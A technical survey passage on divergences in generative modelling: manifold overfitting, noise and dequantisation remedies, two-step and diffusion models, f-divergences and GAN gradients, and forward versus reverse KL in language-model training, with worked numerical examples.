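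Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, use a very small example. The data equal −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, so the "surface" consists of two points and has dimension zero. The model is a mixture of two normals with standard deviation σ. Suppose the normals are already centred on −1 and 1 and are too narrow to overlap. The density at each point is then the weight on that point divided by σ√(2π), and the mean log-likelihood is

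−1.53 − log σ − KL(true weights‖model weights)

The constant combines −½ log 2π with the entropy of the true weights. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are nearly the reverse of the true weights, and the KL divergence from the true weights to them is 0.58 nats. Shrinking σ by a factor of 1.8 raises the expected log-likelihood by about the same amount.

| σ | Mean log-likelihood, weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Mean log-likelihood, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
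|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 1.47 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 3.08 | 2.49 |

The wrong weights at σ = 0.05 have a higher likelihood than the right weights at σ = 0.1. Even weights of 0.99 and 0.01 need a σ only 14 times smaller to match the likelihood of the right weights.

The general theorem covers any smooth surface of lower dimension than the space around it. For any distribution on the surface with a continuous, positive density along it, there is a sequence of full-dimensional densities that approaches that distribution, grows without limit at every point of the surface, and falls to zero away from it. The likelihood can therefore grow without limit even if the chosen distribution does not resemble the data, which Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call manifold overfitting. They construct the sequence by adding normal noise to the chosen distribution and shrinking the noise's standard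 deviation, σ. For a d-dimensional surface in D-dimensional space, the mean log-likelihood of such a model is approximately a constant − (D − d) log σ − KL, where the KL now compares the data distribution with the chosen one along the surface. For digit images with d = 20, the factor D − d is 764. Shrinking σ by 1.3 per cent then raises the log-likelihood by 10 nats, enough to offset a large error in how the model distributes probability among the digits.

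The forward KL over the full space is infinite at every step of the sequence, even while the log-likelihood rises, so maximising likelihood is no longer equivalent to minimising KL. Testing on held-out data does not expose the problem, because new observations lie on the same surface and also get a high density. Unlike ordinary overfitting, in which the model memorises the training points and does badly on new ones, this problem can persist with unlimited data.

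### Whether training goes wrong in this way

The theorem shows that bad sequences exist, but not that training follows one. In the table, the right weights score 0.58 nats higher than the wrong ones at every σ. Maximum likelihood picks weights of 0.3 and 0.7 when σ is fixed, and these remain the best weights at each moment if σ shrinks during training. Expectation-maximisation, the standard algorithm for fitting mixtures, would find them in one step, because it sets each weight to the share of data points nearest to that peak. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe recovery of the true distribution as a coincidence that nobody should expect, which is too strong for a model whose weights and width are separate parameters.

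Gradient-based training can still get stuck before it corrects the weights. Correcting them raises the average log-likelihood by at most 0.58 nats, while narrowing the peaks can raise it without limit. Narrow peaks also require small steps. With plain gradient ascent at σ = 0.01, the centres of the peaks are stable only if the step size is below about 0.0003, and at that rate the weights take tens of thousands of updates to get from 0.8 to near 0.3. Optimisers that adjust the step size for each parameter reduce this problem, but in a neural network the same parameters control both the shape of the surface and the distribution along it, so the two can't have separate step sizes.

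Experiments also suggest that training can go wrong. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trained a VAE on the two-point data and rounded its samples to −1 or 1. The VAE gave x = 1 a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.7. They also trained an energy-based model, in which a network gives each point an unnormalised log density, on data concentrated at the right-hand side of a circle. The model learned the circle but put the highest density at the top. The survey cites work by Koehler and colleagues as evidence that gradient descent does not avoid the problem. These results do not rule out underfitting, since the VAE also put some probability between the two points, which a fully trained model would not do.

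The survey adds that, however the model is trained, any sequence of full-dimensional densities that approaches a distribution on a lower-dimensional set must become arbitrarily large near that set and arbitrarily small elsewhere. A penalty that keeps the density moderate therefore prevents the model from reaching the true distribution.

### Adding noise

The simplest solution is to stop σ from shrinking to zero. In a VAE, the modeller can hold the variance γ of the output noise constant, which bounds the density. In the two-point example, requiring σ to be at least 0.1 makes 0.3 and 0.7 the best weights.

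The drawback is noisy or blurred samples. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 784 pixels moves an image by about 2.8 units in total. A user can leave out the noise, but the network's output alone tends to be blurred. A VAE's training objective penalizes the squared reconstruction error, divided by 2γ, and the information that the latent inputs carry about each image. Telling two equally common images apart adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the penalty. Replacing both with their average adds r²/(8γ), where r is the distance between them. The average therefore has the smaller penalty when r is less than about 2.4√γ. Learning γ avoids this blur but brings back the original problem. The survey reports a proof by Dai and Wipf that, for any γ, some smaller value gives a higher optimum of the VAE objective, so γ keeps shrinking.

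Another repair is to add normal noise to the data. The noisy data have a density, so the KL can be finite, but the model then learns the noisy distribution. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Deep Generative Models*, tested two ways of removing the noise afterwards. One uses Tweedie's formula, which estimates the clean value as x + σ² × (the slope of the log density at x). In the two-point example, this moves every sample near 1 to exactly 1, but it does not correct the weights, because it uses the model's own density. The other method trains the model on many noise levels, with the level as an input, and sets the level to zero when sampling.

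The paper scores samples with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that an image-recognition network computes for real and generated images; lower is better. For a normalising flow, a model that transforms normal noise with an invertible network, the score on the MNIST digits fell from 137.2 to 103.2 with noise alone and to 87.4 with the noise-level input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it stayed at about 223 to 225 in every version. For a VAE on MNIST, it was 197.4 both without noise and with the noise-level input. The paper's explanation is that the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for most models, leaves the density too sharply peaked to learn. More noise would make the density smoother but would also hide more of the detail the model is supposed to learn.

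Adding the same noise to both the data and the model avoids learning a blurred distribution. Adding independent normal noise never makes two different distributions equal, so the KL between the noisy versions is zero only when the clean versions agree. Let the data be uniform on a vertical line segment of length 1, and let the model be uniform on a parallel segment at distance θ. Without noise, the KL is infinite unless θ = 0. With noise of standard deviation σ in both, the vertical coordinates have the same distribution, and the horizontal ones are two normals whose means differ by θ. The KL is therefore

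KL = θ²/(2σ²)

With σ = 0.1, the KL divergence is 50 nats at θ = 1 and 0.5 nats at θ = 0.1. Its slope is θ/σ², so following it downhill moves θ toward the correct value, 0, from any distance.

A large σ makes some errors hard to detect. Using the weights 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.3 and 0.7 raises the KL divergence by 0.58 nats when σ is small, but by only about 0.005 nats when σ = 10. Training also requires the model's density after noise is added, which can rarely be computed exactly. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out in their paper on manifold overfitting that the method of this kind by Zhang and co-workers needs an approximation that limits it to VAEs.

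### Pixel values as whole numbers

Digital images have the same problem for another reason. A pixel usually takes one of 256 whole-number values, so a continuous model can put a narrow spike on each value and raise its likelihood without limit. Dequantisation adds a random number u, uniform between 0 and 1, to each value before training. Because the logarithm is concave, the average log density over the added noise satisfies

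E[log q(x + u)] ≤ log ∫ q(x + u) du

The right-hand side is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the unit-wide cell above x. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the training objective cannot exceed 0.

If we code the two points as 0 and 1 and dequantise them with uniform noise, the data have density 0.3 on the interval from 0 to 1 and 0.7 on the interval from 1 to 2. The right weights give a mean log-likelihood of −0.61, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give −1.19. Narrowing the model's density can't make up the difference, because a density narrower than an interval would miss some of the noisy data.

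For real images, dequantisation removes the infinity but leaves the imbalance. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.29 grey levels, far too little to see, so the images still lie in a very thin layer around their surface. Narrowing the model's density from 256 grey levels to one in each of 764 directions raises the log-likelihood by 764 × log 256, about 4,200 nats, whereas correcting the weights still raises it by only 0.58. The dequantised density also has vertical edges at the sides of each cell, which smooth networks can only approximate. The alternative is a discrete model, which gives each of the 256 values a probability. The survey notes that the best VAEs for images are discrete in this way, and that discrete models do not suffer from manifold overfitting.

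### Reducing the dimension first

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues avoid manifold overfitting by fitting the density in a space with the same dimension as the surface. The first step trains an encoder, which maps each image to a code of d numbers, and a decoder, which maps codes back to images. The second step fits a density to the codes by maximum likelihood. The model then generates an image by drawing a code from this density and decoding it. They prove that the decoded samples follow the true distribution if the decoder reconstructs every data point exactly and the second step learns the distribution of the codes. When the encoder and decoder are smooth, the codes have an ordinary density in d dimensions, so maximum likelihood again minimises a KL that can be finite.

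They tested this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10, using 20-dimensional codes and averaging FID scores over three runs. They compared the two-step model with a VAE, a larger VAE, the larger VAE trained on noisy data, and a VAE with a flow for its latent distribution. This last model has the same architecture as the two-step model, but its parts are trained together. They also tried autoregressive models, which predict an image one pixel at a time, with a continuous density for each pixel.

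| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 197.4 | 188.9 | 311.5 | 270.3 |
| Larger VAE | 184.0 | 179.1 | 300.1 | 257.8 |
| Larger VAE, noisy data | 185.9 | 183.4 | 302.2 | 257.8 |
| VAE and flow, trained together | 163.2 | 158.5 | 252.6 | 261.8 |
| VAE, then flow | 70.3 | 73.0 | 52.9 | 175.1 |
| Larger autoregressive model | 98.7 | 72.7 | 168.3 | 162.6 |
| Larger autoregressive model, noisy data | 34.7 | 23.1 | 149.2 | 136.1 |
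| Autoencoder, then autoregressive model | 72.0 | 76.0 | 60.1 | 186.9 |

The strongest evidence for the two-step method comes from comparing the two versions of the VAE with a flow, which have the same networks. Training the networks separately instead of together improves the score on MNIST from 163.2 to 70.3. Extra capacity does not explain the gain, since doubling the size of the VAE barely improved its score.

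The autoregressive results are less favourable to the two-step method. With noisy data, the one-step model beat every two-step model tested on three of the four datasets, losing only on SVHN. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues judged that the two-step samples looked better for almost all the autoregressive and energy-based models, and marked the corresponding FID scores as unreliable. They may be right, since FID does not always match visual quality, but they judged the samples themselves, and the case for the two-step VAEs also rests on FID. The results support the two-step method much better for VAEs than for likelihood-based models in general.

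The proof also relies on assumptions that can fail in practice. Reconstruction is never exact, and an attempt to use the method on high-resolution images from a GAN failed because the reconstruction errors were too large. The modeller must also guess d. If d is too small, the decoder cannot produce the whole surface, and if it is too large, the codes lie on a surface inside the code space and manifold overfitting can return. For some surfaces no value of d works perfectly. A circle is one-dimensional, but every continuous encoder with one-dimensional codes sends two different points on the circle to the same code. Two-dimensional codes avoid this, but they lie on a curve in the plane, so manifold overfitting can return.

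### Diffusion models

A diffusion model does not have to fit a density to the clean data. Training adds normal noise to the images at many levels, from almost none to enough to erase the image. At each level σ > 0, the noisy data have a density p_σ over the full space. A network learns the score, the gradient of log p_σ, which points towards regions of higher density. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and gradually removes it using the learned scores. A narrow spike in density can raise a likelihood, but it does not similarly reduce the training loss, which is a squared error in the score.

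The two-point example shows why many noise levels are necessary. At σ = 0.1, the scores for weights 0.3/0.7 and 0.8/0.2 differ by 100 at the midpoint, x = 0. But the noisy data have a density below 10⁻²¹ there, so the model gets almost no training samples from which to learn the difference. At σ = 1, the scores differ by only 1, but the density is 0.24, so many training samples fall near the midpoint. The model can therefore learn the weights at high noise and the exact positions of the points at low noise, and denoising from high to low noise combines the two.

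The loss is still connected to the KL. *Tightening the Score Matching Gap for Diffusion Models* (Dupuis, Farghly and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard result that the forward KL from the data to the samples is at most a quarter of the squared score error, summed over the noise process, plus a term that is small if the process runs long enough. For data on a surface, the true score grows like √(D − d)/σ as the noise shrinks. If the network's output stays bounded, reducing the smallest noise level by a factor k adds about (D − d) log k to this bound. The same term made the likelihood grow without limit, but here it adds to the loss. Practical systems therefore stop at a small positive noise level. Dupuis and colleagues also derive tighter bounds for well-behaved networks, and these bounds give the most weight to errors at low noise.

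Low noise is also where the distribution along the surface is hardest to learn. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, show that close to the surface

log p_σ(x) ≈ −(distance to the surface)²/(2σ²) + log(density along the surface) + other terms

The other terms depend on σ and on the curvature of the surface. The distance term grows like 1/σ² as the noise shrinks, while the density term stays the same size. At σ = 0.01, the pull towards the surface is 10,000 times the distance from it, so a score error of 100 moves the balance point by only 0.01. No term that large opposes an error along the surface. If the score is wrong by 1 in a constant direction along a curve, the model's density is wrong by a factor of e for each unit of length. Li and colleagues prove that samples concentrate on the surface as long as the score error grows more slowly than 1/σ², but that the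 right distribution is guaranteed only if the error goes to zero. If the error stays at a constant size, the samples can follow any smooth distribution on the surface.

Li and colleagues trained a score network on ellipses and sampled using only the noise level σ = 0.01. The samples differed substantially from the data distribution. This is a harder test than ordinary diffusion sampling, which starts at high noise and has already divided the probability between distant parts of the surface by the time the noise is low. They acknowledge that their theory does not track errors along the whole sampling path, and that it is stated in terms of the largest score error, whereas training minimises an average. They also suggest multiplying the score by a small power of σ, which weakens the density term while the distance term still dominates. The samples then spread evenly over the surface, which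 makes images more varied but does not recover the data distribution.

Theory from 2026 supports the same division. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) separates the score into a part that points to the surface and grows as the noise shrinks, and a bounded part that depends on the density along the surface. It proposes learning the first part before the second. In *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026) proved that the sampler reaches the data's surface exactly even if the relative score error never shrinks, although it may not recover the distribution on it. With suitable time steps, the distance to the surface falls exponentially with the number of steps.

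*Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that a diffusion model can learn to cover a surface with much less data than it takes to estimate the full distribution on it. With N samples, the error in estimating a full distribution on a k-dimensional surface shrinks like N^(−1/k), so halving the error takes 2^k times as much data, or about a million times as much for k = 20. If the surface is smooth enough, a diffusion model with only coarse scores converges much faster to a different distribution that covers the same surface, with a density within a constant factor of the true one. Such a model can produce convincing new images of every kind in the data while getting their relative frequencies wrong.

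## Divergences built on density ratios

The forward KL averages the logarithm of p/q, the ratio of the data density to the model density. Other divergences apply other functions to the same ratio. Some stay finite when the forward KL does not, and some reach their minimum at a different member of the model family.

### One formula, several divergences

An f-divergence depends only on the density ratio at each point. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, write it as

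D_f(p‖q) = ∫ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)) dx

Here f is convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards, and f(1) = 0. If two densities are equal, their ratio is 1 everywhere, so their divergence is zero. Convexity ensures that no f-divergence is negative.

| Divergence | f(u) | The same thing in another form |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | average of log(p/q) under the data |
| Reverse KL | −log u | average of log(q/p) under the model |
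| Jensen-Shannon | ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of u − 1 | half the area between the two density curves |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares p and q with their equal mixture m. Since m is at least half of p and at least half of q everywhere, log(p/m) and log(q/m) cannot exceed log 2, so neither can the divergence. (Nowozin and colleagues omit the factor of ½ from their function f, which doubles the value.) Zhu, Jiao and Tse define total variation in *Deconstructing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) as the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same event.

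### The cost of missed mass and invented mass

A model q can give zero density to a region that holds data, or put probability where there are no data. In the first case the ratio p/q is infinite, and by convention the region contributes its probability under p times the limit of f(u)/u as u goes to infinity. In the second case the ratio is 0, so the region contributes f(0) times its probability under q.

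The table gives both rates, along with the total divergence when the data are uniform on [0, 1] and the model is uniform on [0, ½], [0, 2] or [5, 6]. The first model misses half the data, and the second puts half its probability outside [0, 1].

| Divergence | Rate for missed mass | Rate for invented mass | Model on [0, ½] | Model on [0, 2] | Model on [5, 6] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0 | infinite | 0.69 | infinite |
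| Reverse KL | 0 | infinite | 0.69 | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An error with a rate of zero still increases the divergence, because it changes the model's density elsewhere. The model on [0, 2] has density ½ where the data have density 1, so its forward KL is log 2. The model on [0, ½] has twice the data density where it puts mass, so its reverse KL is also log 2.

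Arjovsky and Bottou point out that, for image models, reversing the KL moves the heavy penalty from leaving out part of the data to generating fake-looking pictures. Jensen-Shannon and total variation treat the two errors alike and bound the penalty for both. Under total variation, a model that ignores 1 per cent of the data receives a penalty of 0.01, which is useful when that 1 per cent is contamination. Total variation also matters directly when a small model drafts text for a larger one to accept or reject, because the acceptance rate under rejection sampling depends on the total variation between them. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) therefore ranks a total-variation loss above reverse KL, and reverse KL above forward KL.

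### Reverse KL settles on one peak

For the two-peak target, the maximum-likelihood normal was N(0, 10). The best normal under reverse KL nearly matches one of the two peaks, with a mean of about 2.98 or −2.98 and a standard deviation of about 1.02. Near the right-hand peak, the target density is about half that of N(3, 1), so log(q/p) is about log 2 at nearly every point the model generates, and the reverse KL is about 0.69 nats.

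| Fitted normal | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10) | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| N(3, 1) | 8.3 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

A restricted model fitted with forward KL tends to spread over all the peaks (modes) of the target, while one fitted with reverse KL tends to concentrate on one, so textbooks call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. Among normals centred on zero, however, the lowest reverse KL is 0.84, at a standard deviation of about 2.74, and this is a local minimum even when the mean can vary. Gradient descent on the reverse KL, started from the maximum-likelihood fit, therefore ends up between the peaks.

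Jensen-Shannon and total variation can favor either the broad normal or a normal on one peak, depending on how far apart the peaks are. In the table, the broad normal has the lower value of both. The order reverses with the peaks at −10 and 10, where the broad normal with the matching variance has a total variation of 0.76 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of at least 0.29, while a normal on one peak still has about 0.50 and 0.22.

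For well-separated peaks there is an exact result. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoDMD*, consider a mixture of components P_j with weights π_j whose supports do not overlap, and a model that can only equal one component. On the support of P_j the mixture density is π_j times that of P_j, so the log ratio is −log π_j at every point, and

KL(P_j‖mixture) = −log π_j

If the model can fit each component exactly, the minimum is at the component with the largest weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.11 nats at the heavier component and 2.3 at the lighter one. An imperfect fit adds the misfit KL(Q_j‖P_j), so a lighter component can have the lower divergence. For example, a component of weight 0.6 with a misfit of 0.5 nats gives 1.01, while one of weight 0.4 that the model matches exactly gives 0.92.

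Reverse KL penalises the absence of the other components by −log π_j, since a model that covered everything would score zero. The penalty is small for small components. Dropping one that holds 1 per cent of the probability adds 0.01 nats to the divergence. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that reverse KL never penalises the absence of the other components is therefore slightly too strong.

Zhang and colleagues study video generation, where a fast four-step student model learns to imitate a 50-step diffusion model. The usual training method minimises reverse KL, and its videos tend to have weak motion and to resemble one another. Adding a loss on the similarities between samples and between frames raised the score for amount of motion from 71.1 to 86.1 on the smaller of two models. But the 50-step teacher scores only 67.2, which is closer to the student trained without the extra loss, so the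 higher score is poor evidence that the new student recovered missing parts of the teacher's distribution.

A model trained with the reverse KL has trouble recovering a dropped peak because the gradient there is very small. For a softmax model, the gradient of the forward KL with respect to the logits is q − p. Amos gives the gradient of the reverse KL as q(s − KL), where s = log(q/p) and KL is the reverse KL. Suppose the target gives two tokens probability ½ each and the model gives one of them e⁻¹⁰. The forward gradient on that token's logit is −0.5. The reverse gradient is −0.00045, about 1,100 times smaller, because it includes the model's tiny probability as a factor.

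*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that forward KL only requires samples from the target, whereas reverse KL requires evaluating the target's density. When both are possible, it recommends forward KL as more stable, because reverse KL trains on samples from the model, which rarely land outside the region the model already covers. We can't evaluate the true density of photographs or sentences, so minimising reverse KL on them requires estimating p/q from samples.

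### When the choice hardly matters

If the model can match the target exactly and starts close to it, forward and reverse KL lead training along the same path. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that the two gradients agree to first order near the target. When every ratio is close to 1, only the curvature of f at 1 matters, and

D_f(p‖q) ≈ ½ f″(1) ∫ (p − q)²/q dx

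The curvature f″(1) is 1 for both KLs and ¼ for Jensen-Shannon, so when the model is close to the target, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of either KL. For total variation, f has a corner at u = 1, so this approximation does not apply.

If the target gives two tokens probability ½ each and the model gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the gradient on the first token's logit is 0.0500 under forward KL and 0.0497 under reverse KL.

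"Close" here means that every log ratio is small, which is much stricter than a small KL. Suppose the target gives a rare token probability 0.001, the model gives it 0.000001, and the other probabilities match up to rescaling. The forward KL is only 0.006 nats, yet the forward gradient on the rare token is about 145 times the reverse one. Zucchet and Linderman make the general point that large relative errors on improbable tokens barely change the KL, and those are the tokens where the two gradients differ.

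When a family cannot match the target, two divergences that agree near the target can still have different best fits. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) notes that the best fits under the two KLs are comparable only if both lie in the same small neighbourhood of the target. The fits to the two-peak target, N(0, 10) and roughly N(3, 1), clearly do not, but fits under mild misspecification can. In *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation*, Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2022) fitted a model that assumes logistic errors to yes-or-no data generated with normal errors. The best value of the model's one parameter was 1.740 under forward KL and 1.744 under Jensen-Shannon.

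### Supports that do not overlap

When data and model share no support, all the data are missed and all the model's mass is invented. An f-divergence then equals the sum of its two rates, whatever the distributions look like. Both KLs are infinite, Jensen-Shannon is log 2, and total variation is 1. (With logarithms to base 2 the Jensen-Shannon limit is also 1, which is the bound that Weng (2019), in *From GAN to WGAN*, quotes.)

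In the earlier example, the data lie on a vertical line segment and the model on a parallel segment at distance θ. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 at every nonzero θ, whether 0.001 or 1,000, and zero at θ = 0. Its slope in θ is therefore zero everywhere except at θ = 0, where it is undefined, so gradient descent cannot move the model toward the data. As with the two KLs, letting the supports cross does not help. Lui, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is below log 2 only if the two supports coincide over a region, and not merely at isolated crossings.

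### Partial overlap is enough for Jensen-Shannon

A divergence with bounded rates can still guide the fit when the supports partly overlap, even where the likelihood is zero. When uniform distributions on [θ, θ + 1] are fitted to data uniform on [0, 1.2], the forward KL is infinite for every θ. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.06 for θ between 0 and 0.2, 0.38 at θ = 0.7, and log 2 once θ reaches 1.2. It is constant between 0 and 0.2 because every interval in that range misses a sixth of the data, but from a starting point such as 0.7 it decreases as θ moves towards that range.

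Kaji and colleagues encountered the same situation in the Roy model, an economic model of how people choose an occupation. A worker picks one of two sectors in each of two periods by comparing present and expected future wages. A wage in the first sector can be so low under some parameter values that no worker would accept it, whatever the second sector paid. If the data contain a worker who accepted such a wage, the likelihood of the whole sample is zero at those parameters.

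With 300 simulated workers, the likelihood repeatedly fell to zero, even close to the true parameters. When Kaji and colleagues started a standard search routine from a badly chosen point, it stayed in the zero-likelihood region until it reached its evaluation limit and returned a meaningless answer. The Jensen-Shannon loss varied smoothly across the same region. One worker with zero model density adds at most log 2 divided by twice the sample size to this loss, or about 0.001 here, and the other 299 still carry information. The loss stops guiding the search only when every real observation lies outside the model's support and every simulated one lies outside the support of the data distribution.

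Kaji and colleagues do not recommend their method where maximum likelihood is feasible. Their method compares real observations with simulated ones, and when there are equal numbers of each, its estimate has twice the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate. In a simple one-parameter example, it took about 30 seconds with a neural network, while maximum likelihood took less than a second. They expect disjoint supports to cause less trouble in economics than in image generation, because economic data usually have few dimensions.

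### The original GAN and its vanishing gradient

The method that Kaji and colleagues adapted comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. It trains the generator against a second network, the discriminator D, which outputs the probability that a given sample is real. Training adjusts D to raise

V = E_data[log D(x)] + E_model[log(1 − D(x))]

and adjusts the generator to lower it. At a point x the two terms contribute p log D + q log(1 − D), which is largest at D = p/(p + q). The best discriminator is therefore an estimate of the density ratio in another form, obtained without knowing either density. Substituting it back gives

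V = −log 4 + 2 × Jensen-Shannon(p, q)

If the discriminator is optimal at every step, lowering V lowers the Jensen-Shannon divergence. When the generator matches the data, D is ½ everywhere and V is −log 4.

When the supports do not overlap, the best discriminator outputs 1 on the data and 0 on the generated samples, and V is at its maximum of 0. The generator's update multiplies the slope of log(1 − D) at a generated sample by the effect of each parameter on that sample. A perfect discriminator is 0 at and around the sample, so the slope is zero and the generator does not change.

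Arjovsky and Bottou also proved a version of this result for discriminators that are close to perfect. If D's value and slope together differ from the perfect discriminator's by less than ε, the generator's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M bounds how strongly the generated samples respond to the generator's parameters. In an experiment, they trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached 100 per cent accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, which produced good-looking pictures. After 4,000 steps, the generator's gradient had shrunk by as much as five orders of magnitude. Weng calls this a dilemma because the generator gets inaccurate feedback from a poor discriminator and almost no feedback from a good one.

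Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that gradients are weak early in training, when D is close to 0 on the generator's samples. They therefore proposed training the generator to raise log D instead of lowering log(1 − D). If D is computed as a sigmoid of a score, the original loss has slope −D in that score, and the replacement loss, −log D, has slope −(1 − D). When D = 0.001, these slopes are −0.001 and −0.999.

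The replacement minimises something else, however. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that with an optimal discriminator, and densities that exist, its gradient equals that of

KL(q‖p) − 2 × Jensen-Shannon(p, q)

The first term is reverse KL, which fits the common observation that GANs produce convincing pictures but leave out parts of the data. The second has the wrong sign and pushes the distributions apart. Lui and colleagues compared how the two losses weight each generated sample. Apart from a constant that cancels on average, the weight under the log D loss is log((p + q)/(2p)). It grows without limit where the data are absent but never falls below −log 2 where the model has too little mass, so the pressure to fill in a missed peak is bounded. The original loss has the opposite pattern, and Lui and colleagues think it is better suited to finding missing peaks. They call the analysis inconclusive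 because the weights also multiply a term that depends on the network.

The log D loss does not solve the problem of disjoint supports either. Its gradient is the slope of D divided by the value of D, and near a perfect discriminator both are close to zero and consist mostly of estimation error. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that if those errors are independent normal noise, the gradient follows a Cauchy distribution and has infinite variance. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but in their experiments the gradient did grow rapidly and become noisier as the discriminator improved, and updates made with it visibly worsened the pictures.

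Adding noise to both real and generated samples makes their supports overlap, but this helps a bounded divergence less than it helps forward KL. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the two parallel segments, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.11 at θ = 0.1. At θ = 1 it is within about a millionth of log 2 and still effectively flat for training, whereas the forward KL is 50 nats with a steep slope. Arjovsky and Bottou suggest reducing the noise gradually during training.

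### Minimising any f-divergence from samples

Nowozin and colleagues extended the GAN method to every f-divergence. They start from the convex conjugate of f, defined as f*(t) = the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u. For any function T(x),

D_f(p‖q) ≥ E_data[T(x)] − E_model[f*(T(x))]

with equality when T(x) = f′(p(x)/q(x)). Both averages need only samples. A second network represents T and training raises the right-hand side with respect to it, while lowering it with respect to the generator.

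For forward KL, f*(t) = e^(t−1) and the best T is 1 + log(p/q). If the data distribution p is N(0, 1) and the model q is N(1, 1), then log(p/q) = ½ − x and T = 1.5 − x. The average of T under the data is 1.5 and the average of e^(T−1) under the model is 1, so the bound is 0.5 nats, which equals the true KL. A worse T, such as the constant 1, gives a bound of 0. Training the model reduces this lower bound, so if the second network is too weak to represent a good T, the bound can fall while the true divergence does not.

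To test the method they fitted a single normal to a mixture of normals, and compared the results with exact numerical minimisation.

| Divergence minimised | Mean of best normal | Standard deviation of best normal |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, f(u) = (u − 1)² | 0.57 | 1.93 |
| Forward KL | 1.01 | 1.83 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1.31 | 1.75 |
| Reverse KL | 1.58 | 1.63 |

Adversarial training gave means close to these, such as 1.03 for forward KL and 1.56 for reverse KL. For each divergence, the model trained with it scored best. Forward KL, for example, was 0.28 for the model trained with it and 0.35 for the model trained with reverse KL. Nowozin and colleagues conclude that under misspecification the choice of divergence strongly influences the learned model. These fits differ less than the ones on the two-peak target, which are qualitatively different from each other.

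Restricting the second network, T, also changes the result on disjoint supports. If T can be any function, the maximum of the bound for forward KL on the two parallel segments is infinite at every θ above zero, as is the true divergence. If the slope of T cannot exceed B, the maximum is Bθ, which is finite and proportional to the distance between the segments. The dependence on distance comes from the slope limit, because the density ratio is the same at every θ above zero.

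## The choice of divergence in language-model training

Developers of language models use both directions of KL at different stages. Pretraining on existing text can only minimise forward KL. Developers can minimise reverse KL later, when a stronger model or a reward for correct answers can score the text their model writes.

### Text as samples from an unknown source

At each position in a training text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability of the token that did come next, and the average of these losses is the cross-entropy. Summing the logarithms over a passage gives the log-probability of the whole passage, so minimising cross-entropy is maximum likelihood. Aboulalaâ treats the corpus as a sample from an unknown source, the distribution of all passages in the language, badly written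 ones included. The identity linking expected log-likelihood to forward KL then reads, per token,

cross-entropy = entropy of the source + KL(source‖model)

The KL here is the average next-token divergence over contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs. Aboulalaâ adds that, among scores that depend only on the probability assigned to the observed token, the logarithm is essentially the only one whose expected value is uniquely best at the true probabilities.

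Reverse KL would also need the source's unknown probability for each sentence the model writes. A teacher model removes this obstacle because it gives a probability to any sentence, and a reward combined with a reference model can also remove it.

### Forward KL and the model's entropy

Zucchet and Linderman showed that the two KLs behave alike near the target. They also studied how each one changes a model's entropy. A model with high next-token entropy produces more varied text, and reinforcement learning that starts from it has more alternatives to explore.

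Their main result covers any model that ends in a softmax whose logits training can rescale. In one context, the cross-entropy is −E_source[z] + log Σe^z, where z stands for the logits. If every logit grows by a small factor 1 + ε, the cross-entropy changes at the rate

E_model[z] − E_source[z]

which is the average logit under the model's probabilities minus the average under the source's. At a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters no longer lower the loss, this difference must average zero over contexts. The model's entropy is −E_model[z] + log Σe^z, so it differs from the cross-entropy by exactly the same quantity. Therefore

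average model entropy = average cross-entropy = source entropy + remaining KL

The normal fitted to the two-peak target obeys the same rule, with an entropy equal to its cross-entropy of 2.570 nats.

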